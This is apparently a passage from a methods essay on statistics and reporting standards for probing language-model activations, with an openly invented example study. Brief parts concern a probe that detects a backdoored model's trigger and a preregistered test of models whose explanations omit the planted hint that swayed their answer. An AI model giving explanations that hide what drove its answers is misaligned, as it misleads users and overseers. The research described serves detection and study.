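*Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* (Goltermann, Winter and colleagues, 2026) shows how much small samples can mislead without held-out testing. The study used brain scans from 3,401 people to measure how strongly body mass index correlated with grey matter density at individual voxels, after adjusting for age, sex, head size and scanner. In the full sample, the voxel with the strongest association had an R squared of only 0.036.

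They chose five voxels, ranging from the one with the strongest association to one with essentially none, and drew 500 samples at each of 18 sample sizes. In samples of 25 people, the voxel with essentially no association had an average R squared of 0.056 and a maximum of 0.429. Both are about what we would expect by chance. With seven control variables, one predictor and 25 people, the expected R squared when there is no association is 1/17, or 0.059, and the largest of 500 values is typically around 0.46.

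When Goltermann and colleagues fitted the equation on four fifths of each sample and tested it on the remaining fifth, R squared was mostly negative in small samples. The strongest association predicted new people reliably from about 100 participants, and weaker ones needed 400. The voxel without an association did not predict reliably at any sample size, including the full 3,401 people.

These samples of 25 gave extreme values with a single predictor per voxel, so inflated scores can occur without a classifier that has thousands of weights. But the inflated figures are training scores, so they don't discredit held-out scores from small samples. Varoquaux's results do show how imprecise those held-out scores can be.

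The required sample sizes don't transfer to probes either. They are what it takes to detect effects that explain at most a few percent of the variance between people. Classes can be far more strongly separated in a model's activations, so a few dozen labels are sometimes enough. Goltermann and colleagues also cite Marek and colleagues, who found that associations between brain scans and psychological traits don't replicate without thousands of participants. That is a good reason to distrust small brain studies of personality, but it doesn't set a minimum size for a probing dataset.

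### What is easier with a network

A researcher who doubts a probe result can often generate thousands of new statements to test it on by the next day, whereas brain researchers must recruit and scan more people. This advantage disappears for concepts whose examples require real conversations or expert judgement.

Ivanova and colleagues describe neural recordings as noisy and often indirect measures of brain activity. Activations have neither problem. But psychologists also check reliability by giving people two different forms of a test, and networks can do badly on that. Suppose a probe's scores for two phrasings of the same set of claims correlate at 0.5. Averaging over $k$ comparable phrasings gives a reliability of

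$$\frac{0.5k}{1+0.5(k-1)}$$

which is 0.8 for four phrasings. A score from one phrasing can thus be perfectly repeatable and still be a poor measure of how the model treats the claim.

Neuroscientists also defend linear decoders by arguing that a later brain area could plausibly read linearly decodable information. They usually have to guess what that area does. In a neural network, the weights of every later layer are available, so a researcher can check whether any component reads the probe's direction. Gurnee and Tegmark did something similar when they looked for neurons aligned with their probes for space and time.

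The biggest advantage over brain research is that researchers can intervene on a network's activations and rerun it from exactly the same starting state. A person remembers the first trial and gets tired. Brain researchers mostly have to infer what information the brain uses from correlations between decoding and behaviour.

### One model is one subject

Clark pointed out in 1973 that psychologists who studied language treated their participants as a sample but not the test words. If 50 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the result may hold for other people reading the same 40 words but not for other words, because a few unusually easy nouns could produce the difference. He wanted statistical tests to treat both the people and the words as samples.

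Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni found the same fault in brain imaging in 2017. They reanalysed existing datasets with a model that treated the stimuli as a sample, and found that the usual test statistics were 50% to 200% too large in most datasets.

The same problem arises with neural networks. Suppose a truth probe scores 90% on 4,000 statements, 1,000 on each of four topics, and its accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. The binomial standard error is 0.5 points. But if the claim is about accuracy on new topics, the four topics are the sample, and the standard error is about $8/\sqrt4$, or four points. Adding statements on the same topics would hardly reduce this error, and halving it would require 16 topics.

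Psychologists rarely have to worry about having too few people and too many stimuli, but most probing studies have an extreme version of this problem because they test only one model. Testing one model is enough to support a claim about that model, since a company that monitors Gemini doesn't need its probe to work on Llama. A claim about language models in general needs several models, and they should differ in more than size, because models from one family share much of their training data and design. If 14 variants came from two families of six and eight, and results within each family had a correlation of 0.5, the average result would be only about as precise as an average over three or four unrelated models.

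### Psychometric inference in 14 model variants

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, studied 14 model variants with this structure, six from the Llama 3 family and eight from Qwen 2.5. They used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires, with 16 scales in total, on traits such as empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and asked the model to answer the others as that student would.

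They then compared the correlations between scales in each model's answers with those in the students' answers. A slope of 1 means that the model's correlations are as strong as the students', and a higher slope means that they are stronger. Small models had slopes well below 1. The larger instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, had slopes of 1.35 to 1.53.

We should expect any predictor to exaggerate somewhat how strongly its target correlates with its inputs. If a regression predicted loneliness from life satisfaction alone, its predictions would correlate perfectly with life satisfaction, because nothing else affects them. A student's actual loneliness depends on many things that the life satisfaction questionnaire doesn't cover.

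Measurement error in the questionnaires could also contribute, since it lowers the human correlations. Hsu and colleagues corrected for this with the attenuation formula and still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. But that result depends on how they group the questions. With all 16 scales, the corrected slopes fall to between 0.62 and 0.92, and the exaggeration disappears. They argue that this overcorrects, because their reliability formula works badly on scales with only two questions. That is reasonable, but their preferred version treats each questionnaire as a single scale, including one whose ten questions measure five different personality traits.

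Hsu and colleagues trained ridge probes on nine of the models, using the activation just before each answer to predict the student's real answer to a question from a questionnaire that was not in the prompt. In Llama 8B Instruct, 78 of 96 predictions of one scale from another were significant, with an average correlation of 0.29 on held-out students. They then computed the correlations between the predicted scales and compared them with the human correlations. The slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77, a much narrower range than the 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' own answers.

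Shuffling which activation belonged to which student reduced the slope in Llama 8B Instruct from 1.70 to 0.25, so the probes used information about individual students. In a related analysis that predicted whole scales, the slope was 1.96 with the real labels and averaged 0.70 over 100 shuffles. The shuffled slope was probably this high because moving all of a student's scores together preserves the correlations between scales, which ridge regression then reproduces in its predictions.

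As a control, Hsu and colleagues also generated artificial activations from scales with known correlations, added noise, and ran the same probes. The correct slope was 1, but they recovered slopes of 1.03 to 1.11 with little noise and 1.39 to 1.56 with a lot of noise, so much of the apparent exaggeration came from the probe itself.

Suppose two traits correlate at 0.3, and a researcher measures each with independent noise of the same variance as the trait. The noisy scores correlate at only 0.15, as the attenuation formula predicts. But the best prediction of each trait uses both scores, since each score contains some information about the other trait. Because the two predictions share these inputs, they correlate at 0.44, which is higher than the correlation between the traits. The usual psychometric correction raises the observed correlation, so applying it to the predictions would move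 the estimate even further from 0.3.

Hsu and colleagues corrected for the inflation by subtracting an estimated baseline for each model, which left slopes between −0.09 and 0.66. They call these values approximate because the noise estimate behind them came from a different analysis. The gap between the probes and the models' answers also depends on the format of the predictions, since the models had to answer in whole numbers while the probes could predict fractions. Rounding the probes' predictions lowered their average slope from 1.60 to 0.71, below the average of 1.01 for the models' own answers. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the models lose information between the activations and the output.

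After seeing the results, they picked each probe's layer from a range where the slope and the match to the human correlations were high. In the six models where they tested several layers with the main method, the slopes were already 1.35 to 1.60 at the first layer tested, so the choice of layer can't explain most of the effect. It mattered more for a second measure, which they call geometry.

For this measure, they gave the model invented answers that were extremely high or low on one scale, had it respond to open-ended questions, and took the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, which gave one direction per scale. They checked whether scales that correlate in students have similar directions in the model. For Qwen 14B Instruct, this match was 0.66 at the chosen layer and 0.51 at a layer fixed at 60% of the model's depth.

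**Base models.** The geometry was almost absent in all seven base models, which have not had instruction tuning. Yet the probes worked about as well on the two base models they tested as on the tuned versions:

| Model | Geometry match | Probe slope | Match of probe predictions to human correlations | Slope of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.63 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
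| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1.53 |

The similar probe results are less surprising because the probes are trained on the students' real answers. Their predictions therefore tend to follow the human correlations whenever the activations carry enough information from the prompt. Even the probe on Qwen 0.5B Instruct had a match of 0.73. A regression from the answers in the prompt directly to the other questionnaires would show how much of this match requires a language model.

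The missing geometry in base models is also weak evidence that they lack the structure. The probes use activations at the prompt's last token, whereas the geometry comes from activations averaged over up to 128 tokens that the model wrote. A base model that drifts out of the student's role while writing would show little geometry even if it had encoded the student's traits well. Measuring the geometry at the prompt's last token would help separate these explanations.

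Across all 14 variants, models with stronger geometry exaggerated the human correlations more ($r=0.68$, $p=0.008$). The p-value assumes that the variants are independent, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. The correlation was 0.90 among the seven instruction-tuned variants and 0.17 among the seven base ones, but with so few models the difference isn't significant ($p=0.064$). They also steered along directions fitted to the students' scores. In one run on Llama 8B Instruct, the pattern of changes in the model's answers resembled the human correlations weakly but significantly (0.28). With directions from the geometry analysis, the resemblance was 0.14 and not significant. They did not test whether the model relies on either set of directions when it answers as a student.

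## What a probing study should report

Hsu and colleagues picked the layer for each of their probes after seeing the results. Readers can judge how much this matters only because the paper also gives scores at other layers. Several groups have proposed lists of what researchers should disclose so that readers can make such judgements. Four of the lists are for interpretability, and two are for other fields that use machine learning as evidence.

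### Six proposals

*Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction* (Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux, 2020) makes six recommendations for psychiatrists who try to predict illness from brain scans or genetic data. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 32 items in eight sections for any study that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Most probing studies do this, although Kapoor and colleagues exclude typical papers on machine learning methods and call research with foundation models, such as large language models, a grey area.

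Barez and colleagues' survey lists six standards for probing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a workflow that treats every explanation as a statistical estimate. Lin and Liu want papers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for an online platform where researchers would continuously review each other's results and turn what they learn into guidelines.

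| Proposal | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | Control-task baselines; the simplest adequate probe; a causal test; the trend across layers as well as the peak; a distinction between encoding and use; stability across random seeds and data splits |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | The behaviour and inputs to be explained; the error that remains; whether other explanations fit equally well; uncertainty; tests against null models; the scope of the claim |
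| Lin and Liu | Whether the claim is causal, stated in the abstract; the strategy for establishing it; a numbered list of assumptions; a test or possible counter-evidence for each; what changes if they fail |
| Lan and colleagues | Guidelines that stay open to revision; early examples include null baselines, negative cases and an intervention after probing |
| Poldrack and colleagues | No training-set fit as evidence of predictive accuracy; cross-validation around every operation on the data; at least several hundred observations; several measures of accuracy; R squared from sums of squares; k-fold instead of leave-one-out cross-validation |
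| *REFORMS* | Study design; reproducibility; data quality; preprocessing; modelling steps; leakage; measures and uncertainty; limits to generalisation |

A probing study needs both the interpretability proposals, which are mostly about what a score means, and the other two, which are mostly about whether the score is right. A researcher could follow all six of Barez and colleagues' standards and still select features using the test examples, because none of the standards mentions leakage. A researcher could also follow all six of Poldrack and colleagues' recommendations with a probe that only detects which dataset a text comes from.

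The proposals disagree about causal tests. Barez and colleagues include one among their standards for all probing research, whereas Lin and Liu require a causal argument only from papers that make a causal claim. The narrower rule seems better, since a study that builds a monitor, or claims only that a property can be decoded, can be complete without an intervention. Barez and colleagues themselves defend a probe that detects, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a deliberately backdoored model has encountered its trigger. They argue that detection doesn't require an account of the mechanism.

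The advised minimum of several hundred observations is too strict for training a probe when the classes are far apart, but about right for testing one, because smaller test sets leave a wide margin of error. Poldrack and colleagues recommend calculating R squared from sums of squares, not as the squared correlation. A probing study should report both, because a large gap between them, as in the city population example, shows that the predictions only need rescaling.

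*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises a question about rival explanations that also applies to probes, because many different directions can classify the same examples about equally well. A study that interprets a probe's direction should therefore report how much the direction changes when the probe is trained on different examples.

None of the six proposals lists evidence that would support the conclusion that a model doesn't encode a property, such as a learning curve or a planted signal. Barez and colleagues do warn against drawing that conclusion from low accuracy.

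No journal or conference appears to require any of the six, though the evidence is indirect. Kapoor and colleagues write that journals can require their checklist, but they name none that does. The EQUATOR network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, lists their checklist, but the listing doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Lin and Liu ask the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add the rules they propose to existing submission checklists. Lan and colleagues say that interpretability has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. NeurIPS used a submission checklist in 2020, but according to Kapoor and colleagues it didn't cover which population a paper's claims were about.

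### The audit behind the disclosure rule

Lin and Liu base their proposal partly on an audit of ten well-known papers, two of them about probing. They chose the papers deliberately, not at random, and one person coded them. None of the ten had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of those assumptions. None tested an assumption directly, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a measure of success, such as how well a simplified circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the cause, and three more did so in part.

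The audit then grew to 30 papers and two coders, who saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither coder found a section on assumptions, but such a section would be in the main text, so this result adds almost no evidence, though Lin and Liu call it their robust finding. The coders agreed on how fully the authors had disclosed their assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a measure of success in place of a causal argument, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements.

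The ten-paper audit is therefore the better evidence, but as Lin and Liu acknowledge, it is too small and selective to show how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend much on the counts. Anyone who removes a probe's direction and sees the model's behaviour change has to assume that the change reflects the concept and not some other effect of the removal. Readers can't assess this assumption if the paper doesn't state it.

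### A protocol fixed before the test

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) fixed the whole analysis before opening the test data. The study tests whether a language model draws on what caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This sentence raised the rate at which the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but at most 6.4% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

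Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. He used the development questions to build the method and choose the layer, and the selection questions to check the method and freeze the remaining choices. A calculation on each question's identifier determined its group, so nobody could move a question later. The analysis software opened the test set only on an explicit command, could not repeat a completed run, and allowed no more runs after the three planned ones, which used different random seeds.

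The method finds a direction in the activations that encodes which option the expert named. It then erases or replaces the activations' component along that direction and measures how far the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation moves. An effect of 1 means that the prediction moves as far as it would if the prompt named a different option. Eftekharizadeh set three conditions in advance:

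- The 95% interval for the effect excludes zero.
- A control direction reproduces less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that share.
- The control's own effect stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions explained 95% of the held-out variation between prompts that named different options. Erasing them had an effect of 0.0028, which was small but clearly above zero and larger than the effect of erasing random directions with a similar spread. However, directions fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed. A study that used only random directions as a control would have reported a success.

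The separate test set mattered for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection questions, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035, but the effect on the test questions was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

The same model met all three conditions when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component instead of erasing it. However, a check of edit sizes showed that the edit using the real direction had changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled-label control and about 12 times as much as the random one, so the larger edit could explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the imbalance, and did not change the conditions afterwards. Fixing a protocol stops a researcher from searching for a favourable result, but this protocol was missing a condition that limited differences in edit size.

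### Objections

Researchers often make discoveries by trying many prompts and layers without a plan, and strict rules could discourage this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. A fixed protocol also allows exploration, as long as it ends before researchers look at the test set. Eftekharizadeh, for example, abandoned a first method during development because it used a single direction, which cannot encode a choice among up to seven options. If there is no test set, the paper should call its result exploratory, though later papers may still cite it as established.

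Another worry is that the field is too young and will settle on the wrong reporting rules. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can be minimal and open to revision, and that general methods such as steering will outlast particular techniques. They also think waiting would make a growing literature harder to organise. The worry is reasonable, since selectivity is still recommended seven years after its introduction, despite its known weakness with confounds. Reporting separate scores for the probe and each baseline reduces this risk, because readers can reinterpret them if the recommended summary turns out to be misleading.

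Lin and Liu concede that checklists can also become a formality, as do Lan and colleagues. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a study on a model that flags possible heart attacks. The data, the baselines and the reproduction of the main results are all sound. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent", and several components that seemed important had little or no effect on the gap between "urgent" and "not urgent". Checking only that the study reported its measure would not have revealed this problem.

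Controls such as shuffled labels and the bootstrap take little work because they reuse saved activations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random repetitions are enough for a p-value below 0.05. New datasets, second labellers and interventions take far more work. It makes sense to require the easier controls of every study that tests a claim, and the harder ones only when the claim depends on them. Kapoor and colleagues defend the extra work as a "painful necessity", because studies across many fields have repeatedly found reproducibility errors.

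### A complete report for an invented study

The following study and its numbers are invented. It tests whether a linear probe can predict if a statement is true and if most people believe it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and location | One model with 32 layers; activations of 4,096 numbers at the final full stop, a position fixed in advance |
| Examples | 2,400 statements, 60 on each of 40 topics; within each topic, half of the true statements and half of the false ones are widely believed |
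| Truth labels | Reference works; a second checker agreed on 98% of 300 statements |
| Belief labels | Majority of a panel; a second panel agreed on 90% of statements |
| Split unit | Topic: 30 topics (1,800 statements) for training and selection, 10 topics (600 statements) for a single test |
| Preprocessing | Column means, standard deviations and PCA recomputed in every training part |
| Probe | Ridge regression on labels coded +1 and −1 |
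| Settings tried | 32 layers, 13 penalties from 1 to 1,000,000, and either 256 components or all of them: 832 candidates |
| Selection | Highest average AUROC in five-fold cross-validation, with each topic kept in one fold |
| Null | 999 shuffles of the labels within topics, each repeating the whole search |
| Intervention | None |

The researchers chose ridge regression partly because the shuffles then take little compute. The reported AUROC is the average over the ten test topics. The interval is based on the variation between those topics because the claim is about new topics.

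| Result | Truth | Common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 18 (layers 15 to 21 within 0.01 of it) | 27 (no clear peak) |
| Chosen penalty | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Test AUROC | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 95% interval | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.47 to 0.57 |
| Test accuracy | 78% | 51% |
| Permutation p-value | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| AUROC with 480, 900 and 1,800 training labels | 0.77, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.52 |
| Baseline: static word vectors | 0.56 | 0.51 |
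| Baseline: word counts | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Baseline: log probability of the statement | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Baseline: random weights, average of 20 networks | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Word vectors, word counts and log probability together | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| The same three plus activations | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Transfer to another team's dataset | 0.74 | Not tested |
| New probe trained on that dataset | 0.84 | Not tested |
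| Cosine between probes from separate halves of the training topics | 0.30 | 0.02 |

For the belief label, the researchers also planted a linear signal in the activations and repeated the search. They detected the signal in 98 of 100 trials when an ideal probe would have reached an AUROC of 0.80, and in 64 of 100 when it would have reached 0.70. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the belief probe's AUROC is 0.56, below the 0.60 they had set before the test as the smallest signal that would matter.

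### Sentences for the positive finding

| The results permit | They do not permit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A linear probe at layer 18 predicts truth on new topics with an AUROC of 0.86." | "The model knows which statements are true." | The study tested a probe and not what the model does with the information. |
| "Activations raise the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.87 when we add them to three simple baselines." | "The probe responds only to truth." | Other properties may vary with truth, and the score fell to 0.74 on another dataset. |
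| "Common belief does not explain the score, because we balanced it against truth." | "We have found the model's truth direction." | Probes from separate halves of the topics point in quite different directions. |
| "Layers 15 to 21 give similar scores." | "The model stores truth at layer 18." | The differences between these layers are too small to single one out. |
| "We did not test whether the model uses this information." | "The model relies on this information when it answers." | The study includes no intervention. |
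| "These results concern one model." | "Language models represent truth linearly." | Other models may differ. |

The learning curve also supports the claim that more labels would probably improve the probe, because the AUROC was still rising at 1,800 labels. The drop on the other dataset doesn't show that the model represents truth less clearly there, since a new probe reached 0.84 on it.

### Sentences for the negative finding

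According to Eftekharizadeh, the only conclusion to draw from a failed test is "not established". The invented study supports a somewhat stronger conclusion about common belief because it includes a planted signal and an upper bound.

| The results permit | They do not permit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no linear code for common belief at the final full stop." | "The model does not represent common belief." | The information could be at another token or in a non-linear form. |
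| "Our search would very probably have found a signal as strong as the stronger one we planted." | "The activations at the full stop contain no linear code for common belief." | The search missed the weaker planted signal in about a third of trials. |
| "The fitted probe's AUROC on new topics is below 0.60, with 95% confidence." | "The p-value of 0.21 shows that there is no signal." | A high p-value can come from a small test set. |
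| "The same procedure decoded truth from the same statements." | "The model represents truth but not popular opinion." | Truth may simply be easier to decode. |

The belief labels don't explain the failure, because with 90% agreement between the panels, a perfect probe could still reach about 95% accuracy. To make a stronger negative claim, the researchers could probe the other tokens and train a small neural network on the same activations, but they would need new topics to test whichever probe they chose.
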